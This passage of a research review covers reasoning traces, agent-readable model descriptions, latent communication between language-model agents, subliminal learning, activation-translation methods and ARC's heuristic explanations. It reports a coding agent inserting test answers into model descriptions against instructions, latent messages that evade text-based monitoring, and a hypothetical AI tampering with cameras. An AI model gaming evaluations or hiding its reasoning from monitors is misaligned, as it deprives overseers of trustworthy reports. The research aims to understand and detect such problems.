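| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

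In one case, a Llama model trained on incorrect traces produced an irrelevant trace about Hasratyan's job at a Royal Air Force college in February 1959, but then correctly named the museum. A person who relied on this trace to understand the answer would be worse off than with no trace.

However, incorrect traces beat correct ones in only three of the seven comparisons. With the larger Llama model, incorrect traces did worst of all, although Bhambri and colleagues describe that result as consistent with their others. The table also weakens the case for a general conflict between what suits models and what suits people. Training with no traces beat training with correct traces in five of the seven comparisons, so this template seems to have been poor training material. People liked it, but a different trace that they liked equally well might have trained the models better.

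Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided the ambiguities of ordinary language by using mazes. They trained neural networks from scratch to find a path through a 30 by 30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. Each line records that the algorithm has added a cell to its list or finished with one, along with the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. A simple program can therefore check whether the whole trace is valid.

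Researchers trained three networks on the same 500,000 mazes and their solutions. The first received no traces, the second also received the A\* search trace for each maze, and the third received the same traces shuffled so that each was paired with a different maze. On new mazes of the same type, the network without traces solved 10.0%, the network with the correct traces 79.9%, and the network with the shuffled traces 83.3%. None of the shuffled-trace network's correct solutions came with a valid trace.

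Training on shuffled traces helped even more on unfamiliar mazes. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different style of training maze and tested the networks on cave-like mazes, the network trained on correct traces solved 62.1% of them, while the one trained on shuffled traces solved 95.4%.

If we treat the traces as messages, Weller's measure would give shuffled traces a gain of 73 percentage points on the first type of maze, slightly more than correct traces. A shuffled trace contains no information about the maze it accompanies, but it does show what a maze search generally looks like, which may be part of why it helps. Consistency also seems to matter. In a smaller experiment where only some of the traces were shuffled, accuracy fell as the shuffled share grew, then recovered as it approached 100%.

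Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the networks further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct solutions regardless of the traces. This made one network, which had learned from correct traces, better at solving mazes but made its traces worse as explanations. The share of mazes it solved, among mazes of the type it was trained on, rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its traces that were valid fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

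These networks are tiny by current standards and write only maze code. In some cases, their correct answers usually came with valid traces. When the network trained on the first type of maze solved new mazes of that type, 97.7% of the traces were valid.

### Why a trace might help without explaining

*State over Tokens* (2025) offers one way to understand such results. A language model writes in small units called tokens. It produces each token through a separate computation that depends on the text so far, so earlier tokens can store intermediate results for later steps. The paper distinguishes these reasoning tokens from the "reasoning text", which is what the same tokens mean to someone who reads them as English. The model could use a token as a stored value whether or not its ordinary meaning describes the computation, so a person who reads the trace as English could misunderstand what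 the model computed.

Kambhampati, who worked on both the maze and the question-answering studies, has a looser hypothesis that traces are like the words people mumble to jog their memory, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). On this view, almost any words will do if they make the right answer more likely to come up. The article also mentions a 2024 New York University study in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. The dots contain no text to misunderstand, and the benefit most likely comes from the extra computation.

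The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine agreed that findings from small open models may not carry over to the latest commercial ones, whose makers don't publish the raw chains of thought. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed critical papers from the previous summer, but his specific objection was to a different set of experiments, by Apple, whose results he attributed to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

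Commercial practice already separates explanations for machines from explanations for people to some extent. *Position* (Kambhampati et al., 2025) notes that production models can hide their intermediate tokens and show users only a summary. The summary is easier to read, but users must then rely on it to represent the intermediate tokens, which may themselves misrepresent the model's computation. This matters to anyone who hopes to monitor models by reading their chains of thought.

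### Tools designed for agents to read

In the studies of traces, text that suited models was either long and tiresome or wrong. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, designed explanations for a machine reader, and the result was quite different.

They started from the premise that language-model agents now do much of the data analysis, using statistical tools that often produce charts for people to look at. They looked for tools whose output an agent could use more easily. Each tool is a model that predicts a number from the columns of a table, such as a house's price from its size and location. The reader sees only the model's printed description of itself.

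A coding agent, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, searched for new models. It edited a model's code, then measured how accurately the model predicted on 65 datasets and how well a language model could understand the model's description. It saved the results and tried another idea. Nine runs of this loop produced 467 new models.

To measure understanding, Singh and colleagues wrote 200 tests, partly based on earlier experiments with people, including those by Lage and colleagues. In a typical test, they generate artificial data from a known formula, such as $y = 3x_0 + 2x_1$ plus some noise, and fit the model to it. OpenAI's GPT-4o then reads the description and answers a question such as what the model predicts for $x_0 = 2$ and $x_1 = 0$. Other questions ask which feature matters most, how the prediction changes if one input rises, or which input would produce a given output.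 The score is the share of correct answers, so it directly measures simulatability with a machine as the recipient.

The coding agent could see its results on 43 development tests. The researchers held back the other 157 to find out whether the descriptions worked for new questions. They needed this precaution because some of the new models' descriptions contained answers to the development tests, even though the researchers had told the agent not to do this. The problem was most noticeable in the Codex runs with the highest reasoning effort, where some models scored well on the development tests and much worse on the held-out ones.

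Weller's measure has the same weakness. A list of test answers improves the reader's performance and easily fits within a size limit, but it explains nothing about the model. The held-out tests showed the difference, and Singh and colleagues found the cause by reading the descriptions themselves, which they could do only because the descriptions were short and in a form that people understand.

The honest models still did well. TabPFN, a neural network for tables, predicted most accurately of the existing tools but scored only 0.17 on the held-out tests of understanding. A new model called HingeEBM scored 0.71 and was nearly as accurate, with an average rank of 0.19 against TabPFN's 0.16, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.69 for understanding but predicted much less accurately than either.

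Singh and colleagues then gave ten of the new models to four data-analysis agents and tested them on BLADE, a set of 13 research questions with data and expert analyses. GPT-4o graded the agents' work from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity. Average scores rose by 73% for GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 47% for Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 32% for Claude Code and 8% for Codex. Copilot with Gemini had the lowest initial score and rose from 4.36 to 7.52, while Codex started at 8.09 and had little room to improve.

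Recommending two existing packages in the same way made little difference, so the recommendation by itself doesn't explain the gains from the new package. But the new package came with a guide to using its models, which may have contributed. A language model assigned all the grades. The most detailed measure of success reflects what GPT-4o could understand from a text, as do the tests that shaped the tools.

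### Short displays and hidden models

The successful machine-readable explanations were short, unlike the long table of 793 exact values in the loan example. Singh and colleagues examined ten of the best models and found that many had a fixed limit on the size of their description. One was a decision tree with four possible outcomes. Others used a fixed number of features or rounded their coefficients. Existing models whose descriptions grew with the data were among the hardest for GPT-4o to use.

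People have limited working memory, so they would probably like these qualities too. The language model also struggled with some tasks that would be hard for a person. On a development test with 12 features that all affected the result, as many as in the loan example, it answered correctly for only 24% of the models. Some descriptions lacked the necessary information, so this score doesn't measure arithmetic alone. Still, a short and selective explanation evidently helped a machine that had only the text to work from.

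When the researchers used the newer GPT-5.4 as a stricter reader during the search, the resulting designs were even more familiar. Most were variants of linear regression and small decision trees, forms that statisticians had developed for people. The best new model scored 0.73, against 0.69 for ordinary linear regression.

But some of the descriptions are short because they omit part of the model. HingeEBM, for example, predicts in two stages. The first stage adds up straight-line pieces, so the effect of a feature can change at certain thresholds. If enough error remains, a second, more complex model corrects it. The printed description covers only the first stage and replaces the pieces for each feature with a single straight line. It also has the heading "Ridge Regression", the name of a different, simpler method.

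Singh and colleagues give an example with artificial data in which a feature $x_2$ adds 1.5 per unit above zero but only 0.3 per unit below it. The description reads

$$y = 1.9688x_0 + 0.5194x_1 + 1.5351x_2 - 0.1190.$$

If $x_2 = -2$ and the other two variables are zero, a reader would calculate about −3.2. The formula that generated the data gives −0.6, and the hidden second stage is meant to bring the model's prediction close to that value. The reader would therefore be wrong about the model's prediction and would think the model is much simpler than it is.

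The tests penalise some of these mistakes, since many of the correct answers come from running the full model. But the tests use artificial data, often generated by a simple formula, while the accuracy scores come from the 65 other datasets. The hidden stage may have little effect on predictions for the artificial data and a large effect elsewhere. HingeEBM's 0.71 for understanding and its high rank for accuracy therefore don't show that a reader of the description can predict what the model will do on realistic data. When GPT-5.4 acted as the reader, HingeEBM's score was 0.50. GPT-5.4 more often declined to answer when the description lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly.

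Accurate simplifications can be useful to both people and machines, and people use them all the time, as in the lender's letter. But the letter isn't presented as the whole model, while a description headed "Ridge Regression" can lead readers to treat a rough equation as exact. An agent that can run code could at least compare the equation with the model's real predictions, which a person with only the printed text cannot do.

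### Reading an explanation and training on one

The two lines of research seem to conflict. Most of Bhambri's models did best with long traces that people disliked, while GPT-4o did best with short descriptions of a kind that people have used for decades. The models used these texts differently, which probably explains much of the conflict. Bhambri's models trained on thousands of traces, which changed their weights, and learned to write similar text before answering. GPT-4o's weights did not change, and it instead read one description and answered a question about it, as a person reading an explanation would.

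On this view, a text can be good training material for a model without being a good explanation for anyone, including another model. The shuffled maze traces are the clearest example. What helps language models that read explanations may be closer to what helps people. This is conjecture, because no people took part in Singh's experiments and the researchers say it is unclear how well their scores reflect human understanding.

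Their tests would be easy to give to people, because each one needs only a printed description and a question. Bhambri's experiment is harder to adapt for people. A fair version would have participants study one kind of trace and then answer new questions without help, so that Weller's measure would apply to them as it does to a model. CoTemp QA would be a poor choice for this, because the researchers picked it partly for being easy for ordinary people. Participants who already get nearly everything right can't improve much, whatever the quality of the traces.

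## What do software agents gain by communicating without words?

When one language model writes to another, it turns its internal numbers into text, and the receiving model turns the text back into numbers. Latent communication skips both conversions. Researchers who build such systems hope to save time and send richer messages. There is good evidence for the time savings, but it is much harder to show that the receiving model uses the richer content.

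### What a model discards when it writes a word

For each input token, a language model keeps a list of numbers, called a state, and updates it layer by layer. After the last layer, it uses the latest token's state to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one.

When a language model picks one token, it discards the probabilities of the others. If it gives "Paris" 51% and "Lyon" 47% and writes "Paris", nobody reading the text can tell how close the choice was. CIPHER, a method from 2023, keeps more of this information. According to *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), it sends a weighted average of the numerical representations of the tokens in the vocabulary.

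Information is also lost inside the network. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) cites earlier research which found that about halfway through the layers, a model's state for a named thing also contains facts about it from the model's training. Later layers drop some of these facts as they shift to predicting the next word. A model that has read "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" may therefore represent that Alice is in Greece, although the next token it writes is only "She". To pass that fact on in text, it would have to write another sentence and run the whole network once for every token.

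### How much a state could carry

One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most

$$\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17 \text{ bits}.$$

A state made of 4,096 activations, each stored at 16 bits, occupies

$$4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits},$$

which is as much as about 3,900 tokens could carry.

But 65,536 bits is only the state's storage size, and a list of 4,096 random numbers would take up just as much space. A model that reads ten tokens can end up in at most $128{,}000^{10}$ different states, so its state can't reveal more than about 170 bits to someone who knows the model's weights. The state may still be valuable, because it contains the results of computation that the receiver would otherwise have to do, and it may draw on facts that the receiver never learned.

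*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower theoretical estimate. By its calculation, one state can express as much as 236, 377 and 471 tokens in Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, respectively. Treating each activation as one of three values, instead of the 65,536 that 16 bits allow, gives matching figures. The calculation also assumes that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their states. A receiver may be able to use far less than a state could express.

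### Passing a state to another model

Ramesh and Li's method needs no training. Model A processes its prompt as far as layer 26 and stops. Model B processes a different prompt to the same layer. The researchers then replace B's state for its last token with A's, and B runs its remaining layers and generates an answer. Adding or averaging the two states mostly worked less well.

In one test, only agent A's prompt included Alice's location, and agent B had to name the country she was in. With two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the agents, B answered 2% of the questions correctly with no message, 77% with a written message from A, and 83% with A's internal state. A single model given both prompts answered 86% correctly.

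Ramesh and Li then had a 3-billion-weight and an 8-billion-weight Llama model work together on 100 questions from each of seven harder question sets. They compared passing states with a debate in text, where each model answers, reads the other's answer and revises its own. Passing states used less than a quarter of the computation and scored higher on five sets. On formal logic it scored 47% against 37%, a relative gain that the paper's abstract reports as a "27.0% improvement". The methods tied on law, and the debate scored higher on grade-school mathematics, by 75% to 64%. This is probably because a written answer contains the working, whereas model A passes on its state after reading the problem but before working through it.

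Other systems pass one model's key-value cache to another. As a model reads, each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens matter and takes in their values. *Beyond tokens* (2026) explains that a model that receives the cache can continue as if it had read the text itself.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) connected different models this way in *Cache-to-Cache*. They trained a separate network, the fuser, to combine the sender's cache with the receiver's, and left both models unchanged. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, answering a question took 0.45 seconds on average, against 1.6 seconds when the sender wrote an analysis for the receiver to read. Accuracy also rose. The table shows their results averaged over four multiple-choice tests.

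| What the receiver had | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The question only | 37.0 |
| The question only, after fine-tuning on the fuser's training data | 41.5 |
| A written analysis from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6 |
| A fused cache from a second copy of itself | 46.4 |
| A fused cache from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0 |

The fused cache beat the written analysis by more than five points and the question alone by 11. But only about 1.5 of those 11 points depended on the sender being a different model. The rest remained when the sender was a copy of the receiver, which had no information the receiver lacked. The fuser also has about 480 million weights of its own, nearly as many as the models it connects, and the text baseline had no comparable training. Fu and colleagues report that the fused cache varies in slightly more independent directions than the receiver's own, which they interpret as richer meaning,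 but adding noise could have the same effect.

These methods work only under certain conditions. Copies of one model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a trained adapter, according to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026). Ramesh and Li passed states between model families without an adapter, but the results were uneven. When a small Qwen model passed its state to Gemma-2-2B, Gemma's score for writing biographies fell from 83 to 73. Both parties also need access to the models' internals, which companies that sell the use of a model over the internet rarely give.

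### Reasoning without words

A single model can also pass states to itself. Coconut, a 2024 method, feeds a model's last state back in as its next input instead of a written token, so part of the chain of thought never becomes text. CODI, from 2025, trains a model to compress written reasoning into such states. LatentMAS, by Zou and colleagues, combines reasoning in states with the exchange of caches and needs no training.

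LatentMAS uses several copies of one model in different roles, such as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each agent before the solver reads its instructions, feeds its own state back in as input for a few dozen steps and passes its cache to the next agent. Only the solver writes text. Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS was about four times as fast as the same agents exchanging text, and 2.8% more accurate on average. They call the transfer lossless because the receiver's output is the same as if it had processed the sender's states itself. Even so, the receiver may be unable to use the information.

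### Does the receiver use the message?

*LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested LatentMAS against a stricter baseline. In the control condition, the solver still had the other three agents' instructions in its context, but those agents contributed no reasoning. Another condition replaced every latent input with zeros. The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven benchmarks.

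| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Four roles, instructions only | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| Four roles, text messages | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| Four roles, latent messages | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| Four roles, zeros as latent inputs | 78.9 | 82.6 |

Agents did worse with latent messages than with no messages or with zeros in their place. In Qwen3-8B, the larger model, the main cause seems to be a faulty conversion. A state from the last layer doesn't have the right form for input to the first layer, so LatentMAS multiplies it by a matrix meant to correct this. When Yang and colleagues removed the matrix, accuracy recovered to 81.5%. In Qwen3-4B the matrix changes almost nothing, yet accuracy still fell from 79.5% with one latent step to 64.3% with 80 steps.

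It isn't clear why these results differ so much from Zou's. Zou and colleagues tuned their settings and averaged three runs, while Yang and colleagues ran each condition once with 20 latent steps. Their baselines also differ. On medical questions, a single Qwen3-4B agent scored 47.7% in Zou's experiments and 68.0% in Yang's, higher than the 66.3% Zou reports for the latent agents. Part of the gain Zou reports over a single agent may therefore reflect a weak baseline.

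Yang and colleagues also measured what the states contain. They trained a simple classifier to identify which branch of a science a question came from, based on 20 successive states of the planner. With Qwen3-8B, the classifier scored 62 out of 100 on states from an agent writing text and 23 on latent states. A classifier with no information scored 6. Each set occupies about 1.3 million bits. A receiver might extract information that a simple classifier misses, but the large difference between sets of equal size shows that raw capacity indicates little about how much usable information the states contain.

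Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, swapped the messages. Besides its proper message, the receiver got one that the sender had produced for a different question. If $U$ is average accuracy, the effect of communicating splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{proper}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{swapped}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{proper}} - U_{\text{swapped}}).$$

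Only the last bracket measures how much the message's content helps with the question at hand. On 60 competition mathematics problems, LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B gained 15 points over no message. A message about the wrong problem still gave 8.3 of those points, and the other 6.7 depended on receiving the right one. With Qwen3-8B and 40 problems, the gain was 10 points, of which only 1.9 depended on the right message, and that figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On easier arithmetic problems, the 4B model's overall change of −1 point combined a loss of 6.2 from receiving any message with a gain of 5.2 from its content.

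Like the shuffled maze traces, a latent message can improve performance without conveying any information about the problem. But the 4B results suggest that the recipient does receive some of the content. The samples are small, and both critical papers study one method that involves no training.

Trained channels may do better. In *Learning to Communicate* (2026), researchers jointly trained a system to produce and use latent messages, and accuracy in one comparison rose from 50.0% with no latent steps to 76.7% with ten. The paper also reports an advantage over text agents fine-tuned on the same data, which is a fairer comparison than one with untrained text agents. But extra steps add computation, so a swapped-message test would be needed to find out how much of the rise comes from the messages' content.

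### Numbers that pass on a trait

Models can also pass information to each other through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then have it continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They train a student model on the sequences, which never mention cats. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats and may even answer with a cat pun.

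Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passes from teacher to student mainly when both start from the same base model. Their mathematical explanation is that if two networks begin with the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The numbers apparently don't need to contain a code for "cat" that a reader could decipher. The preference did not pass when the researchers put the number sequences in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them.

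The effect may also depend on the training method. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. Its analysis covers open models, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used to train GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

The number sequences are not an explanation in the sense of helping a recipient answer why or how questions. The student acquires the teacher's preference without learning where it came from. But it gets better at predicting the teacher's favourite animal, so the sequences would still score well on Dhurandhar's error ratio and Weller's gain, as some wrong and irrelevant reasoning traces did.

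It is harder to say whether latent messages can be explanations. The state from which B learned Alice's location conveyed only a fact, as the sentence "Alice is in Greece" would. But a state could also explain something. Suppose the lender's model were a neural network that sent its state to the broker's agent after scoring the applicant. If the agent could work out from the state that she needed to fix both her card balance and her recent applications, the state would explain the refusal to the agent, even if no person could interpret its numbers. Experiments on latent communication have mostly measured whether the receiver gets more answers right, which doesn't show whether it could use a state in this way.

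### Translating activations into words

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, took on the problem before large language models existed. They studied agents that had learned to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. Ordinary translation systems learn from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and no such pairs exist for these messages. Andreas and colleagues therefore defined a message's meaning by what it leads a listener to believe about the speaker's situation. If $x_a$ is the speaker's situation, $x_b$ the listener's and $z$ the message, its meaning is the probability distribution

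$$p(x_a \mid z, x_b).$$

The translation of an agent's message is the human phrase whose distribution across situations is most similar to the message's. Suppose a driving agent sends a certain list of numbers almost only when it is about to enter a crossroads. If people in that situation usually say "I'm going first", that phrase is the translation. The method always returns the nearest available phrase, even if it is a poor match. Ramesh and Li suggest similarly interpreting activations by the beliefs they produce in a model that receives them.

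Newer methods train language models to translate activations into English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of a model to take the original's activations as input and answer questions about them. They tested the oracles on models with known hidden properties, so they could check the answers, and the oracles matched or beat earlier methods. Outside such tests, the correct answer is usually unknown. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists vague answers, invented details and the lack of a way to verify faithfulness among the method's problems. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an oracle can also fail to put into words a concept that is present in the activations.

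*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that describes a model's activations in English and has a built-in check on the descriptions. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation vector $h$. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$, so the description has to contain enough information to recover $h$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used independent methods to confirm findings from real audits. On a test that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the autoencoders did better than agents without them.

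Accurate reconstruction doesn't make a description true. The two models train together, so they could come to use words with meanings that only they share. If the verbalizer always wrote "dogs" for baking recipes, the reconstructor could learn to turn "dogs" back into the right vector. Training starts from ordinary summaries of the text the model has read, which makes such a code less likely at first. The Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* uses nearly the same example but does not call the description false, because an implausible description might still reflect the computation.

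*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that during training, descriptions became more useful for predicting what the model would do but also included more details that the context didn't support. The paper proposes a different training signal, based on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, and reports that it limits the invented details without making the descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint influenced a model or that the model made something up. Performance improved on all their tests early in training but later declined on some.

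Even an accurate description of an activation may not explain much, an objection that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes in its title. A description can distinguish one activation from all the others, as a fingerprint identifies a person, without explaining how the model arrived at it or what the model will do next.

### Untranslated or beyond comprehension?

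So far, researchers have read only ordinary information in latent messages, such as the country Alice is in or the branch of science a question belongs to. Zou and colleagues found that their agents' latent states lie in much the same region as the states behind written answers, and they built a debugging mode that turns latent steps into text. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Dilgren and Wiegreffe check whether a model needs its latent reasoning steps and, if it does, recover written reasoning that can be verified.

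Length isn't a serious obstacle either. On Zou's theoretical estimate, 40 latent steps of Qwen3-8B could express at most about 15,000 tokens, which a person could read in an hour. The text might still be hard to follow if many of its parts depended on one another, as in the loan model with interactions. It might also require concepts that people have no words for and would first have to learn. But no experiment has yet found a latent message with either property, so the evidence supports only the claim that these messages are partly untranslated. Even partly untranslated messages are a concern for people who monitor models by reading what they write.

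Researchers could combine the two lines of research to test directly whether words can capture a latent message. They would have a verbalizer describe the message, rebuild the message from the description alone and give the rebuilt version to the receiver. If the receiver did as well as with the original, the words would have captured everything it used. To rule out a private code, a person or a model that had not trained with the verbalizer would also have to draw the right conclusions from the same words. If the receiver still did worse than with the original, however long and careful the descriptions became, that would be the first sign of content that English can't easily express.

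## Can an explanation of a neural network be useful if nobody reads it?

A verbalizer turns activations into words so that a person can read them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies how to keep powerful AI systems from acting against people's wishes. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a plan to explain whole neural networks in a formal language and give the explanations to an algorithm rather than a person. The algorithm would calculate how often a network does something disastrous.

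ARC openly gives up human readability. An explanation could be as large as the network itself and "as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". People would still choose the question, design the algorithm and read its answer, which might be a single probability. ARC thinks giving up readability is necessary because it believes networks contain mathematical structures too complex for people to understand in full. It states this as a belief, and the worked examples in its posts are simple enough for a person to follow.

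### Proofs about a small network

The strictest explanation of why a network performs well is a proof that it does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, with funding from ARC. They relied on mechanistic interpretability, which means studying a network's weights to work out what algorithm it has learned.

The researchers trained 151 small networks, from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers studied the weights and found that a network gives more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then copies the number it attends to most.

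The simplest proof is to run a network on all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs and count the correct answers. This would take far too much computation for a large network, but knowing the network's algorithm allows shortcuts. For example, the researchers proved that a network must give the correct answer for an input with four different numbers if it does so for certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers. They devised 102 proof strategies, five of which appear below with rounded figures.

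| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it proves | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the whole account of the algorithm | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without one mathematical trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Use the crudest approximation of two parts | 4 million | 0.0003% | 8,000 |

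The second strategy takes about four million times less computation than the first and still proves that accuracy is above 95%. Reducing the computation further saves less and weakens the result much more.

The last column shows how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof's account of its structure is right. Shorter proofs generally left fewer, so Gross and colleagues conclude that short proofs both require and provide understanding. The pattern is clear across the large steps in the table but weaker among the shortest proofs, where a proof strategy that uses twice the computation sometimes leaves half as much unexplained. The proofs also didn't lead the researchers to any major new insight about the networks.

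Faithfulness also mattered. Some of the proofs assume that one part of the network responds only to the size of each number. Among proofs of the same kind, the proven accuracy was higher for networks that fitted this assumption more closely. A program can therefore grade an explanation by the proof it makes possible, without anyone judging whether it sounds convincing. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses this idea to compare explanations of networks that had learned operations from abstract algebra. The paper's own explanation gave shorter proofs of higher accuracy than the earlier ones.

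Shorter proofs prove less largely because of small errors that have no pattern. A proof that approximates several parts of a network must allow for all the errors pushing in the same direction. In one of Gross's attempts, this allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof established nothing useful. Another obstacle is that people have had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activations of many layers into simpler features. The method gives meaningful bounds for single layers of a small language model but not for the whole model.

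### Assuming no connection until one turns up

ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) points out that a proof must account for every interaction between the parts of a network, even accidental ones. Proving that a pattern is absent is often very hard. For instance, mathematicians can't prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although that is the obvious estimate for anyone who knows of no pattern in them.

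A heuristic explanation is ARC's proposed mathematical object for this kind of reasoning. It treats the parts of a computation as unrelated unless somebody has pointed out a connection, then gives a best estimate. Take the formula

$$(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) \text{ and } (x_2 \text{ and } x_3),$$

where each $x$ is true half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so if the brackets were unrelated, the formula would be true 1/16 of the time. But both brackets contain $x_2$, and the right answer is 1/8. A heuristic explanation that mentions the shared $x_2$ gives the right estimate. A proof never needs revising once it is correct, while a heuristic explanation may need revising whenever somebody finds another connection. Its reliability depends on how thoroughly people or programs have searched.

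Researchers who describe networks in words already reason this way. If a unit in an image network responds to curves and feeds into a later unit that also responds to curves, they may conclude that the first helps activate the second. Another unit could cancel the signal, but they assume none does unless they find one. ARC wants to make such assumptions explicit and apply them to the whole network, without anyone having to find a name like "curve detector" for each part.

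ARC tried this on the networks that Gross's team had studied, following roughly the same reasoning as the second proof in the table but estimating the errors instead of assuming the worst. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, unlike a proven minimum, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

### Measuring an explanation by surprise

Someone has to decide which of two heuristic explanations is better, and if no person can read them, the test has to be mechanical. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which uses the formula

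$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the details that the explanation relies on but doesn't explain. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. Both are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. A lower total means a better explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves use the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs true for all 256 combinations of inputs.

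| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss. An OR gate with random inputs gives true three quarters of the time, so noticing it reduces the remaining surprise to $256 \log_2(1/0.75) \approx 106.25$ bits. Specifying OR rather than AND takes one bit. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits and removes only slightly more than 15 bits of surprise. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite result from the other, so the circuit computes "A or not A", which is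 always true.

A person can easily understand this explanation, but the formula would work equally well for one with a million patterns, because it doesn't refer to a reader. Even a huge table of memorised facts would count as an explanation of a network that had only memorised them, as long as no other explanation had a lower total. The result does depend on what else the circuit might have been. If the final gate could have been any of four types, noticing that it was an OR would have added two bits to the total. ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* calls surprise accounting an informal framework with many missing details.

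### Two uses for an unread explanation

ARC mainly wants to estimate the probability of rare, very bad outputs. Suppose a developer has a program that recognises catastrophic outputs. The obvious way to find out how often a model produces them is to test it on random inputs, but a model that fails once in a billion billion cases would almost certainly pass. ARC imagines a case in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

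$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

The developer could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million samples, while direct testing would take about $10^{18}$. The developer could then train the model to lower the estimate without ever seeing a catastrophe. But the estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

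The other use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags inputs where a behaviour arises for an unusual reason. ARC illustrates it with an AI system that guards a diamond. The cameras normally show the diamond because it is there, but they would show the same picture if the system had tampered with them. A program with an explanation of the normal case could raise an alarm when the picture looked right for some other reason. No person would have to understand the explanation, as long as the program could check whether it still applied.

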